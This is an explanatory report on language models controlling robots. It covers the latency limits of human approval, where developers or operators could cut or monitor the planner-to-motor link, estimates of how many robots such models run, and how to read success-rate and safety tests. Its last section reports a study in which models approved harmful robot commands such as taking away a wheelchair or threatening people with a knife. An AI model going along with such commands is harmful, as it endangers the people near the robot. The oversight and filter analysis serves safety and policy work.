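Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes FAR-1 as a base for robot software. It can outline objects, estimate their distance and generate images of how a scene will look next. Its main network is a *mixture of experts*, which activates only some of its parts for each input and so needs less computation than its size suggests. Amazon says FAR-1 can produce 34 tokens from a new camera image in under 200 milliseconds. If a developer retrained it to output plain action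 tokens, that would be enough for four complete commands for the arm in the example, or a little over 20 commands a second. This is too slow for direct control at 50 commands a second but fast enough for a planner. FAR-1 could also serve as the backbone for an action expert.

Some developers now start from models of video instead of language. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter robot model adapted from one trained mainly on video, along with images and audio. The company says that frontier reasoning systems plan well but that delay and size limit their practical use. A robot model built from a video model could fall outside even the full ban, unless the part that reads the user's instruction comes from a language model. If developers move in this direction, a rule based on whether a model was derived from a language model will cover fewer robots each year,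 even if no one weakens the rule.

### Working through the timing

Suppose the arm executes 50 commands a second. Each command then takes 20 milliseconds, and a chunk of 50 lasts one second. If moving the cup takes ten seconds, the job needs 500 commands, which contain 4,000 numbers.

A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to what they see, and by then the arm has executed 12 commands. If the owner spent two seconds judging each one, the ten-second job would take nearly 17 minutes. The approval would also mean very little, because an ordinary person can't tell from eight joint angles whether the cup is about to hit the tap.

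Approving whole chunks would take only ten decisions, and a simulator could show each movement in advance. But the arm would stop after every second of motion to wait for approval. If someone moved the cup during the wait, the chunk would be out of date before the arm began it.

A plan is much easier to approve. "Pick up the cup, carry it to the sink, put it down" takes a few seconds to read, and the owner can object if the cup is full of hot coffee. But that approval doesn't cover everything the planner does afterwards. Parada says that ER 2 can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Three hundred decisions in five minutes would be one a second, and some would be responses to failures that the original plan didn't allow for. An operator could ask for new approval only when the planner departs from its plan, but then software has to determine what counts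 as a departure.

Stopping a robot is easier than approving its movements, because the person only has to act when something looks wrong. But a gripper moving at half a metre a second travels about 12 centimetres before a person watching it reacts.

The same calculation shows a limit on what a large model can control. Hansen and Xu report that when ER 2 identifies the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it is off by 0.96 seconds on average. At 50 commands a second, that error spans 48 commands, almost a whole chunk. ER 2 can judge that the cup has reached the sink, but a faster system has to control the grip.

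Running the model far from the robot adds more delay. The first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, kept its backbone in a data centre and ran a small action decoder on the robot. Google DeepMind put the time from camera image to commands at about 250 milliseconds, long enough for the robot to carry out 12 or 13 commands. Sending commands in chunks hides this delay, since the robot can carry out one chunk while it waits for the next, but the commands are then based on an older view of the room. Developers can partly correct for this. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, covers VLASH, a method that gives the VLA a prediction of where the robot will be when it executes the commands.

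Prediction doesn't help if the connection fails. In a two-second interruption, the arm runs out of commands after at most one second. The arm can then hold still, but a humanoid in the middle of a step may fall over. Ten-second chunks of commands would cover the interruption, but the robot would then take up to ten seconds to respond to a child's hand on the counter.

This is why makers move the fast model onto the robot. Google DeepMind gives network delay and lack of internet access as the reasons for On-Device 2. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects the same pressures to affect the whole industry, and it expects safety to suffer because developers now prevent much misuse of language models by keeping them on their own servers, and a copy on a robot is harder to secure.

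Planners can stay remote for longer, because a pause of a second between steps does little harm, but no firm technical barrier prevents moving them onto the robot too. In *Multi-Agent Robotic Control with Onboard Vision-Language Models*, a simulated warehouse robot gets all its planning from a small desktop computer with 96 gigabytes of memory available to its graphics processor. FAR-1's 62 billion parameters would fit in that memory at 8 bits each, though the computer might run the model too slowly to be useful. Compression can reduce the memory needed. BitVLA, another entry in *Towards Agentic Robots*, stores each weight as one of three values. A 7-billion-parameter model stored this way would need about 1.4 gigabytes instead of the usual 14.

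### Where someone could cut the connection

The developer that trained the model, the company that makes the robot, and the operator who runs it can each interrupt these routes. The table shows the main points where each could do so.

| Route | Where to cut | Who could do it | What the robot's owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared skills | Remove a skill from the menu | Robot maker or operator | That skill, including its harmless uses |
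| Prepared skills | Require approval of each choice | Operator | A few seconds for every skill |
| Written program | Hold the code until someone has tested it | Robot maker or operator | New programs in the middle of a task |
| Written program | Limit the functions that the code may call | Robot maker | Any program that needs the missing functions |
| Action tokens | Disable the conversion from tokens to movement | Robot maker | Everything the VLA has learned to do |
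| Action expert | Separate the expert from the backbone | Developer | Usable movement, until someone retrains the expert |
| Action tokens or action expert | Filter commands before they reach the motors | Robot maker | Useful movements that the filter blocks by mistake |
| Planner above a VLA | Block the planner's calls to the VLA | Developer, robot maker or operator | Long tasks and the planner's safety checks |
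| All routes | Cut power to the motors | Operator | All movement, and a humanoid may fall |

The link between a planner and a VLA is the most practical place to enforce a motor-command ban or a frontier-model ban. The messages on that link are readable and infrequent, and the robot keeps much of its value without them because the owner can still tell the VLA directly to "pick up the cup." Separating a VLA's action expert from its backbone would leave the expert with no means of locating the cup or interpreting the request.

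Software can also monitor these points without blocking everything, and *Towards Agentic Robots* lists several such tools. RoboGuard checks a language model's plan against safety rules that depend on the situation. Safety Chip blocks individual actions that break a rule and prompts the model for another. CORE works closer to the motors, marking unsafe regions in the camera's view and filtering the controller's commands. A filter at that level is fast enough for 20-millisecond commands and works whichever model produced them. However, it can only detect dangers visible in the movement, and pouring bleach into a cup looks much like pouring water.

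On every route, a developer that hosts its model can also stop answering requests. This works immediately for ER 2 but has no effect on a VLA that already runs on the robot or on a program that the model wrote earlier.

The planner's link also has a weakness, because a VLA that accepts text will accept it from a person, a small planner or a frontier model. If a developer cuts off one planner, the owner can connect another with fairly little work. A robot maker could require every instruction to carry a digital signature from an approved sender, but an owner who controls the robot's computer could remove that check.

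## Counting the robots that language models already control

Keeping language models off robots will be harder once many working robots depend on them. Market researchers regularly publish counts of humanoids, the robots most closely associated with these models, but they group them by maker and use, which doesn't show what software controls them. An estimate of how many robots language models control has to start from shipments and subtract the robots they don't control.

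### A procedure for counting

Start with the number of robots that makers have shipped, *S*, and estimate three fractions:

- *r* is the share of shipped robots that someone uses regularly. It leaves out robots in storage, on display or in a short trial.
- *a* is the share of those that choose their own movements. It leaves out robots under teleoperation (remote control by a person) and robots that repeat a fixed routine.
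- *m* is the share of the remaining robots that run a model made from a language model, or take instructions from one.

The number of robots under a language model's control is then:

N = S × r × a × m

Suppose a maker has shipped 1,000 robots. If customers regularly use 60 per cent of them, half of those choose their own movements, and half of that group run a VLA, the count is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 150. A full ban would stop roughly these 150 robots. The count for a frontier-model ban would also exclude robots whose models are too weak to qualify as frontier.

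The evidence on regular use is indirect. Galbot, a Chinese maker of robots for shops and factories, says it has deployed more than 1,200 robots (Modern Robotics & A.I., *China's humanoid robot makers explained*, 2026). Estimates from the market research firm Counterpoint imply that Galbot shipped about 1,900 in the first nine months of 2026 alone. Some of the difference may be robots waiting for installation, and the company's figure may also be older. Rentals make regular use even harder to judge, because a robot rented to perform at a trade fair may then go unused for weeks.

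The second fraction is hard to estimate because a robot can be teleoperated part of the time. It might stock shelves by itself all morning but need a remote operator whenever a bottle falls over. Counting hours would be more accurate than counting robots, but shipment figures don't include hours. Robots installed in factories aren't necessarily autonomous either. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* describes AIR, a humanoid from the Swiss startup Embodied AI, as "teleoperated from day one" and also as working in real factories.

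The last fraction depends on whether a model descends from a language model, which the label "foundation model" doesn't establish. Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines, calls its PRIME-1 a foundation model. The company trained it on 20 million images from its own warehouse robots to judge the shape and position of packages, a task that doesn't require language. Amazon's DeepFleet, the traffic model discussed earlier, is also excluded at this step. It represents the warehouse floor as a grid whose cells robots can occupy, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*.

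A count can also wrongly include robots whose language model controls only speech. For example, a reception robot may use a language model to answer visitors' questions while its arms repeat a few recorded gestures. If the model also chooses which gesture comes next, the robot does belong in the count, because choosing from a menu of prepared skills is one of the four routes from a language model to a motor.

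### Five counts of the same six months

Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100 humanoids to more than 40,000. The lowest comes from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm whose figures appear in GDN Online. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000. IDC, another market research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

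Two Chinese industry bodies gave much higher figures. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance put shipments by Chinese makers alone above 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 put China's shipments above 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

AgiBot and Unitree are the two largest makers, and both are Chinese. The last column of the table subtracts them from each total.

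| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | About 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 | About 5,300 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 | About 11,400 |
| Application Alliance | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | Not given | Not given | Not given |
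| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000, China only | Not given | Not given | Not given |

IDC credits both leading makers with fewer robots than Counterpoint does, but its total is higher because it counts more than twice as many from the other makers. IDC probably includes more small companies or a wider range of machines. It isn't obvious which machines should count as humanoids. Galbot's S1, for example, has two arms but moves on wheels, and UBTech, another large Chinese maker, reports its "full-size" humanoids separately.

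Sources also differ on what counts as a shipment. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China includes only external sales, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), and leaves out prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers use themselves. Estimates for 2025 appear to have used a looser definition. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* lists Tesla among the makers that shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids that year. But HumanoidMegaHub gives 2027 as the shipping date for Tesla's Optimus, so the earlier robots were probably for Tesla's own use.

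Much of the data comes from the robots' makers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., and the estimates change as companies disclose more. In January 2026 the research firm Omdia put Unitree's 2025 total at 4,200 humanoids, according to TechNode (2026). By June, Omdia's figure was above 5,000, according to Fortune (2026), and Unitree's share prospectus gives 5,215. The January estimate was about a fifth too low, even though Unitree is one of the best-documented companies in the industry.

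A Forbes article excerpted by Counterpoint Research notes that Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global rank the top five makers identically and both put Unitree's market share at 31 per cent. Both firms could be right, or both could be relying on statements from the same companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The Committee of 100's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. It covers six months but is higher than Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of the year. AgiBot can't account for the difference, because it told Global Times that it had built 20,000 humanoids in its entire history by September (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). If Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot and Unitree are about right, the remaining Chinese makers must have shipped over 23,000 robots in those six months, more than four times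 Counterpoint's figure for all other makers worldwide. A much broader definition could produce such a number, and an industry body has a reason to prefer one.

For the procedure, 19,000 to 25,000 is a reasonable range for *S* in the first half of 2026.

### The third quarter and the 45 per cent rise

Counterpoint estimated on December 3, 2026, that makers shipped over 16,000 humanoids from July to September, which took the total for the year past 38,000. HumanoidMegaHub reported this as a rise of 45 per cent but didn't say what it was compared with.

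The base can't be the same quarter of 2025, because makers would have had to ship about 11,000 humanoids in that quarter. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives 16,000 for the whole year. At least 5,500 of those came in the first half, which leaves at most about 10,500 for the third and fourth quarters together.

The 45 per cent growth figure probably compares the 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 with the average quarter in the first half, which was 11,000 (half of 22,000). If shipments were already rising during the spring, growth from the second quarter to the third was less than 45 per cent.

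UBTech supplied over half of the quarter's increase. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives AgiBot 28.8 per cent of the quarter's shipments, Unitree 26.1 per cent and UBTech 19.8 per cent. AgiBot's share works out at about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than in its average quarter earlier in the year. UBTech's works out at nearly 3,200, against fewer than 1,000 in the previous six months combined. Infox.ru connects UBTech's rise to a new series of robots that interact with visitors. According to Eastmoney's *今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the quarter's growth across all makers.

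### Who buys humanoids

Most buyers are in China. Koetsier reports, from IDC's data, that Chinese companies made 95 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), also using IDC's data, reports that customers in China bought 77.9 per cent of the units. Roughly one in six of the world's new humanoids therefore went from a Chinese maker to a buyer abroad. The average price was just under $30,000, down from about $37,000 a year earlier.

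Few of these robots do productive physical work. In Counterpoint's breakdown, entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data account for more than 60 per cent of shipments. Service and guidance roles account for about 19 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent and warehousing for 5 per cent. IDC's data are similar. Koetsier reports that 69 per cent went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8 per cent a year earlier.

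TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this. It repeats the count of 19,100 and says that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70 per cent of it. The conflict may come from the word "commercial", which also covers companies that rent out robots for entertainment. Counterpoint says that China's entertainment rental market makes heavy use of AgiBot's small X2.

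Most robots in the largest category don't belong in the count. Stage robots tend to repeat prepared routines, and people usually operate the robots in data-production centres to make the recordings that the centres produce. Research robots are an exception because many laboratories test VLAs on them, but these are supervised experiments that a restriction would probably exempt.

That leaves the 37 per cent of robots in service, manufacturing and warehousing, or about 8,100 of Counterpoint's 22,000. If half of them are in regular use, half of those choose their own movements, and half of those depend on a language model or a descendant of one, the total is about 1,000 robots. It rises to nearly 4,200 if each fraction is 80 per cent and falls to about 65 if each is 20 per cent.

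These three fractions are invented, and plausible values for them change the answer by a factor of 64, while the highest and lowest shipment counts differ by a factor of about two. A survey of what software a few hundred working humanoids run would therefore reveal more than another count of shipments.

### Warehouses

Humanoids are a small part of the robot population. According to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by AWS, more than five million industrial robots are at work, and almost 250,000 professional service robots were shipped in 2025. Nearly half of those service robots were for transport and logistics. By comparison, Counterpoint's figures imply that about 1,100 humanoids went to warehouses in the first half of 2026.

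Amazon has the largest known fleet of warehouse robots. It announced its millionth robot in 2025, when the fleet worked in more than 300 facilities. The robots mostly move shelves, carts and packages, and they did this before Amazon had a language model for them.

Amazon says its FAR-1 model now runs on about 500 production robots, a number that also appears in HumanoidMegaHub. That is 0.05 per cent of a fleet of a million robots. The true share is probably a little lower, because the fleet has presumably grown since 2025. The company plans a tenfold increase in 2027, which would put the model on about 5,000 robots, or 0.5 per cent of a fleet of the same size.

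The figure of 500 also doesn't show what FAR-1 does on each machine. On some robots it may only give a conventional controller information about nearby objects. The full ban would still cover those robots if we interpret "influence" broadly, but a motor-command ban would cover only robots on which FAR-1, or a model built on it, produces the movement.

Amazon's Proteus is a clearer case of a language model giving instructions, but only in a new version that is not yet in European warehouses. The current Proteus moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms in the dock areas of 25 US sites, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). In June 2026 Amazon showed a successor that takes conversational instructions and can work across the warehouse floor. "You tell it what needs to be done," said Scott Dresser, a vice president of Amazon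 Robotics, and the robot works out the priority, route and timing. Amazon expects to introduce it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Until then, it adds nothing to the European count. The current robots at the 25 US sites share its name but shouldn't be counted as conversational.

Agility Robotics's Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic storage boxes, has done paid work in a US warehouse since 2024. Agility was among the makers that shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025. Agility said that year that the network coordinating Digit's balance and limbs had fewer than a million parameters and learned in simulation. Such a network is not derived from a language model, so a Digit counts as controlled by a language model only if one gives it instructions.

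### Factories and the power grid

Applying the 13 per cent share for manufacturing to Counterpoint's total gives about 2,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Most of them are probably not doing regular production work. According to Infox.ru, Counterpoint's associate director Ethan Qi says that humanoids in industry and logistics are still used mainly in experimental projects. IDC (2026) also described manufacturing and logistics as being at the early pilot stage.

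Chinese makers have the largest figures for robots already delivered:

- AgiBot says that more than 1,000 of its robots work in Chinese factories, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. This is about 5 per cent of the 20,000 or more it says it has sold. Counterpoint mentions groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.
- UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to its half-year report. Many of its customers are car and electronics manufacturers. The company has raised its target for the Walker S series to 5,000 robots in 2026, but that is a target.
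- Galbot says its robots have worked at plants belonging to companies including Bosch, Siemens, Toyota and Hyundai. It has also developed VLAs for industrial use, so its factory robots are among the likelier ones to run a model with a language model in its ancestry.

US companies have delivered far fewer. Omdia estimates that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune. Tesla is converting part of its car plant in Fremont, California, to build Optimus, but the production line is still under construction, so it adds no robots to the count. Agility has a contract to put Digit in a farm-equipment factory in Kansas, also in 2027. Apptronik's best-documented work with a VLA is still the Mercedes-Benz trial.

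Figure probably has the highest share of robots controlled by a language-derived model, because it built Helix on a vision-language model. Even if every robot it shipped in 2025 ran Helix every working day, they would add only a few hundred to the count.

Conventional arms are by far the largest group of robots in factories. Most follow fixed programs, so the share controlled by language-derived models is almost certainly well below 1 per cent. But if developers converted even 1 per cent of the five million arms, that would be 50,000 machines, more than all the humanoids that Counterpoint counted in the first nine months of 2026. A restriction that covered only humanoids would therefore miss a large group of machines that developers could connect to the same models.

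Tao and Zhang report that X-Humanoid, a Beijing robotics centre, has paired its software with a language model from State Grid, China's main electricity company. A representative said the resulting robots can read work orders, interpret the task, find their way around and inspect electrical cabinets by themselves, and that they already work at demonstration sites in several provinces. A few robots next to high-voltage equipment could matter more than a thousand in theme parks. This is an argument for a named-actuator ban, which could apply to the cabinets however few robots can reach them.

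### Shops and public places

Shops may have the highest share of robots that qualify. AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store* reports that the Japanese company Telexistence has deployed over 300 robots with major convenience-store chains. Its existing robots run on VLAs that it trained on teleoperation recordings. In principle, all of them could pass every step of the procedure, although the company's remote operators may still take over some of the work.

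Galbot has robots in about 200 shops across nearly 50 Chinese cities. Its work with the delivery company Meituan in pharmacies has moved from a pilot to routine operation, so these robots are more clearly in regular use than most factory humanoids. It is less clear how many of them choose their own movements, because fetching a known box from a known shelf needs very little improvisation, and an older kind of program could do much of it.

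The growth in theme parks and reception areas is harder to interpret. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in the Chimelong parks in China by the end of 2026. Robots that greet and guide people need to speak and navigate, but they can do both without a model that controls their arms. If a language model decides where a guide robot should take a visitor, the robot belongs in the count. Otherwise, the language model may only handle conversation while an ordinary navigation system moves the robot.

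### Homes

Counterpoint's categories give a rough upper limit on household use. Entertainment, research, data production, service, manufacturing and warehousing together account for more than 97 per cent of its total, which leaves fewer than about 700 humanoids in six months for all other uses. Some household robots may be counted in those categories. Unitree sells its cheapest humanoid to individuals from $4,900, and an enthusiast's purchase could count as research or entertainment, though such a robot is unlikely to be doing housework.

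Companies have announced much more. UBTech has started a brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home. California-based 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. Orders don't show whether the robots have been delivered or what they can do once they are.

1X was open about NEO's need for teleoperation. It planned to let owners schedule sessions in which a remote employee would guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before its release, a person controlled it remotely for every task. That was more than a year ago, and such robots improve as their makers collect data, so teleoperation may no longer account for all of the work, but there is no good basis for estimating its current share.

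A useful figure for homes would be the share of a robot's working hours in which a person directs its movements. If a robot does chores for ten hours a week and an operator controls it for four of them, its teleoperated share is 40 per cent, but a language-derived model still moves it for the other six hours. The robot therefore belongs in the count, even if its owner mostly values the operator's help. It would still be of some use under a full ban because the operator could take over the remaining hours, though this would cost more and a stranger would be looking through the cameras during that time.

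### The totals by setting

Published counts cover about 3,000 working robots with a plausible connection to language-derived models: Amazon's 500 with FAR-1, Telexistence's 300, Galbot's 1,200 and AgiBot's 1,000 in factories. Some of these will fail one of the tests, while some robots at other companies would pass. The true number outside laboratories is probably in the low thousands, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the world's industrial robots. A full ban would therefore stop few machines that anyone relies on today, but it would also stop the pilots that companies hope to expand.

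The table gives shipments where no figure for use exists. Its humanoid shipments are Counterpoint's for the first half of 2026.

| Setting | Robots in use, or shipped | Share run by language-derived models | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warehouses | Over 1 million in use | About 0.05% | Moderate for the 500 robots, low for what FAR-1 controls |
| Humanoids in warehouses | About 1,100 shipped | Unknown | Low |
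| Industrial robots of all kinds | Over 5 million in use | Probably well below 1% | High that it is small, low for any exact figure |
| Humanoids in factories | About 2,900 shipped, and AgiBot claims over 1,000 in use | Unknown | Low, because most projects are pilots |
| Japanese convenience stores | Over 300 in use by Telexistence | Possibly nearly all | Moderate, from the company's account |
| Galbot's shops, pharmacies and factories | Over 1,200 in use | Unknown, possibly high | Low |
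| Service and guidance humanoids | About 4,200 shipped | Unknown, and speech may be the only link | Low |
| Entertainment, research and data production | Over 13,000 shipped | Probably low outside laboratories | Low |
| Power-grid inspection | Demonstration sites in several Chinese provinces | Probably high for X-Humanoid's robots | Low |
| Humanoids in homes | Probably fewer than 700 shipped | Unknown, as is the teleoperated share | Very low |

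## Reading the tests of task success and safe behaviour

Few robots run on language models today, and the number will grow quickly only if those robots work well enough for owners to keep them. Makers report how well a robot works as a *success rate*, the share of attempts in which it did what someone asked. Fewer tests cover safe behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous instruction or stops a robot when a person comes close. Both kinds of score depend heavily on the test setup.

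### How to read a success rate

Twenty-five attempts are too few to estimate a robot's long-run success rate precisely. A robot that puts 24 out of 25 cups in the sink has a success rate of 96 per cent, the same as one that puts away 960 out of 1,000. But a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the first robot runs from about 80 per cent to almost 100, so it might fail once in five attempts or once in a thousand. For the second robot, the interval is about 95 to 97 per cent.

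The success rate also depends on what the testers count as a success. They may or may not count a cup that reaches the sink chipped, on the third try, or after four minutes. Help from people can change the rate even more. If a robot finishes 80 of 100 jobs alone and another 16 after an operator pushes the cup back within reach, its maker could truthfully report either 80 or 96 per cent. Anyone judging how much an AI can do without people needs the lower figure.

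Finally, robots do best with objects and rooms like those in their training recordings. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, reports how changing these affects performance. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed tabletop robot, using eight versions of a vision-language-action (VLA) model and five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in the top pocket of a lunch bag. It scored each trial as a success or a failure. Even the ordinary trials included instructions that were reworded, misspelled or in Spanish.

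The team then altered the scenes. For its best version of the model, adding a soft toy to the table reduced performance least, adding a coloured cloth reduced it more, and asking for an object the model had never handled reduced it most. All the versions tested this way did poorly with unfamiliar objects. In simulated runs, the robot often went to a familiar object instead. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it approached a banana. Approaching a banana is harmless, but the same mistake could lead the robot to pick up a knife.

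Google DeepMind also acknowledges this weakness in its newer small model, On-Device 2, whose model card describes it as limited on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and its successor

Google DeepMind published success rates for 11 kinds of task when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The figures below are from Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), which copied them from the company's charts. The same version of the VLA controlled all three robots.

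| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Same | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Same | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Same | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Same | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo 2 with simpler Inspire hands, using its whole body | Pick up an object from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Same | Pick up an object from a table | 68.4% |
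| Same | Pick up an object from the floor | 45.7% |
| Franka Duo arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Same | Gather a set of tools | 78.9% |
| Same | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The light bulb results show that an average across tasks would be misleading. The same hand on the same robot unscrews a bulb nearly every time but screws one in about a third of the time. Utomo explains that a loose grip is enough to unscrew a bulb, while screwing one in requires the hand to keep the bulb aligned as it turns. The two-fingered grippers did better overall than the five-fingered hands, although the tasks differed.

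All five results for the five-fingered hands are multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests that each task had 25 attempts. (With 100 attempts per task, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand.) If so, the true rate for screwing in a bulb could be from about 18 to 57 per cent, and the differences between the four harder tasks mean very little. The gap between unscrewing and the rest is much too large to be due to chance.

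These are the developer's own tests, and humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the release contained no independent results. Competitors usually publish less. Utomo, who works for a company that sells customer-service AI, found that Figure and Tesla had published no similar figures and that Physical Intelligence had published some, relative to a baseline. A company that releases only videos can look more capable than one that reports a 32 per cent success rate, so the available numbers don't show which robots are best.

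Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November 2026. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than the earlier model's, depending on the type of task, with the work done 20 to 30 per cent faster. These are relative gains, so a 100 per cent gain on a rate of 32 per cent would bring it to 64 per cent. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three individual results:

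- Closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0 to 93 per cent.
- Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29 to 75 per cent.
- Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush rose from 0 to 52 per cent.

This is a large improvement in three months, if the two models had comparable training for these tasks. The older model may have scored zero because it was generally clumsy, or only because it had not been trained with that toolbox. The product page for 2.5 now advertises "human-level dexterity", but people succeed far more than half the time when they sweep up rubbish with a brush.

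### The 96 per cent on the Mercedes-Benz lines

Google DeepMind reported a 96 per cent success rate for the Mercedes-Benz trial, in which Apollo 2 sorts metal brackets. This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the robot worked on active production lines. However, 凤凰网 reports that the company didn't disclose how long the work lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving.

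Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, according to 宋. This is encouraging for a factory, because a few weeks is a short time to set up a new job. Because of that training, though, the 96 per cent applies to a model tuned for these brackets and containers, and can't be used to predict how often Apollo 2 would put away the right pan in a home.

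Suppose that 96 per cent is the chance of success on each attempt, and that one attempt doesn't affect the next:

- The chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.96²⁰, or about 44 per cent.
- In 500 attempts the robot fails about 500 × 0.04 = 20 times.
- To fail only once in 500 attempts, it would need a success rate of 99.8 per cent.

Raising the success rate from 96 to 99.8 per cent means removing 19 of every 20 failures. The higher rate is also hard to prove, because a tester would have to watch about 1,500 attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was at least 99.8 per cent.

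The 96 per cent figure implies a more reliable robot if each attempt covers more than one bracket. If Google DeepMind counted a success each time the robot correctly filled a container with 20 brackets, then 96 per cent per container implies 99.8 per cent per bracket. The same figure could therefore describe a robot that drops one bracket in 25 or one in 500.

A robot can also correct some mistakes if it notices them. Utomo reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner from July, is 82.4 per cent accurate at judging from video whether a task succeeded. Suppose the robot catches that share of its failures and retries each of those tasks once, again with a 96 per cent chance of success. About 99.2 per cent of jobs would then succeed, leaving about four failures in 500 jobs instead of 20. These would include the failures that the robot mistook for successes, which a person is least likely to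 hear about.

### Language models as planners and helpers

A robot can also fail because its planner chose the wrong step. Sharrock and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, examined planning separately in *Butter-Bench* (2025). They gave language models control of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and set it office errands related to delivering butter, such as working out which of several packages probably contained the butter. None of the errands required grasping. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95 per cent on the same tasks. Models did worst at planning routes with several steps and at understanding what people around them expected. A model that Google had trained specifically for robots did no better than general ones.

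That was more than a year ago, and much stronger models have replaced all those in the test. More recently, Google DeepMind tested ER 2 as a planner directing three kinds of helper. According to Utomo, it completed 74 per cent of tasks when a person operated the robot remotely, 60 per cent when a real VLA moved it and 43 per cent with a VLA in simulation. The previous planner, ER 1.6, scored 64, 49 and 37 per cent. These scores aren't comparable with those from Butter-Bench because the tasks differ.

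With a human operator, the failure rate was 26 per cent. The planner probably caused most of those failures, because a person rarely fumbles a grasp and can guess what a vague instruction means. A perfect VLA would not fix failures caused by the planner. One likely cause is that ER 2 often misjudges how far a job has progressed. When Hansen and Xu asked it to sort video frames into five levels of progress, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time, which was better than its competitors.

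Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a language model can help people who don't know much about robots. Eight Anthropic employees without robotics expertise formed two teams, and each tried to get a four-legged Unitree robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's model. That team finished seven of eight tasks, and the other finished six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors, which is tedious work with confusing documentation.

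With only two teams, a single talented programmer could account for much of the difference. But the kind of help matters for keeping AI off actuators, because a frontier model that never controls a robot can still make it easier for an amateur to connect one. The models are much less capable when they drive the motors directly, as the low scores in Anthropic's later simulated kitchen tests indicated.

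The experiment also produced a near miss. The Claude team told its robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, without noticing that the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. Nobody had given a harmful instruction, and the robot carried out the command correctly.

### Tests of what models agree to do

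Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham ran the best-known study of harmful instructions. They described everyday situations to language models, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older person at home, and asked them to respond to instructions that involved injury, abuse or crime. They based the harmful tasks on earlier research and FBI reports about stalking and other abuse that uses technology.

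*Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (King's College London, 2025) reports that every model tested failed. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife or to photograph someone in a shower without consent. One proposed that a robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

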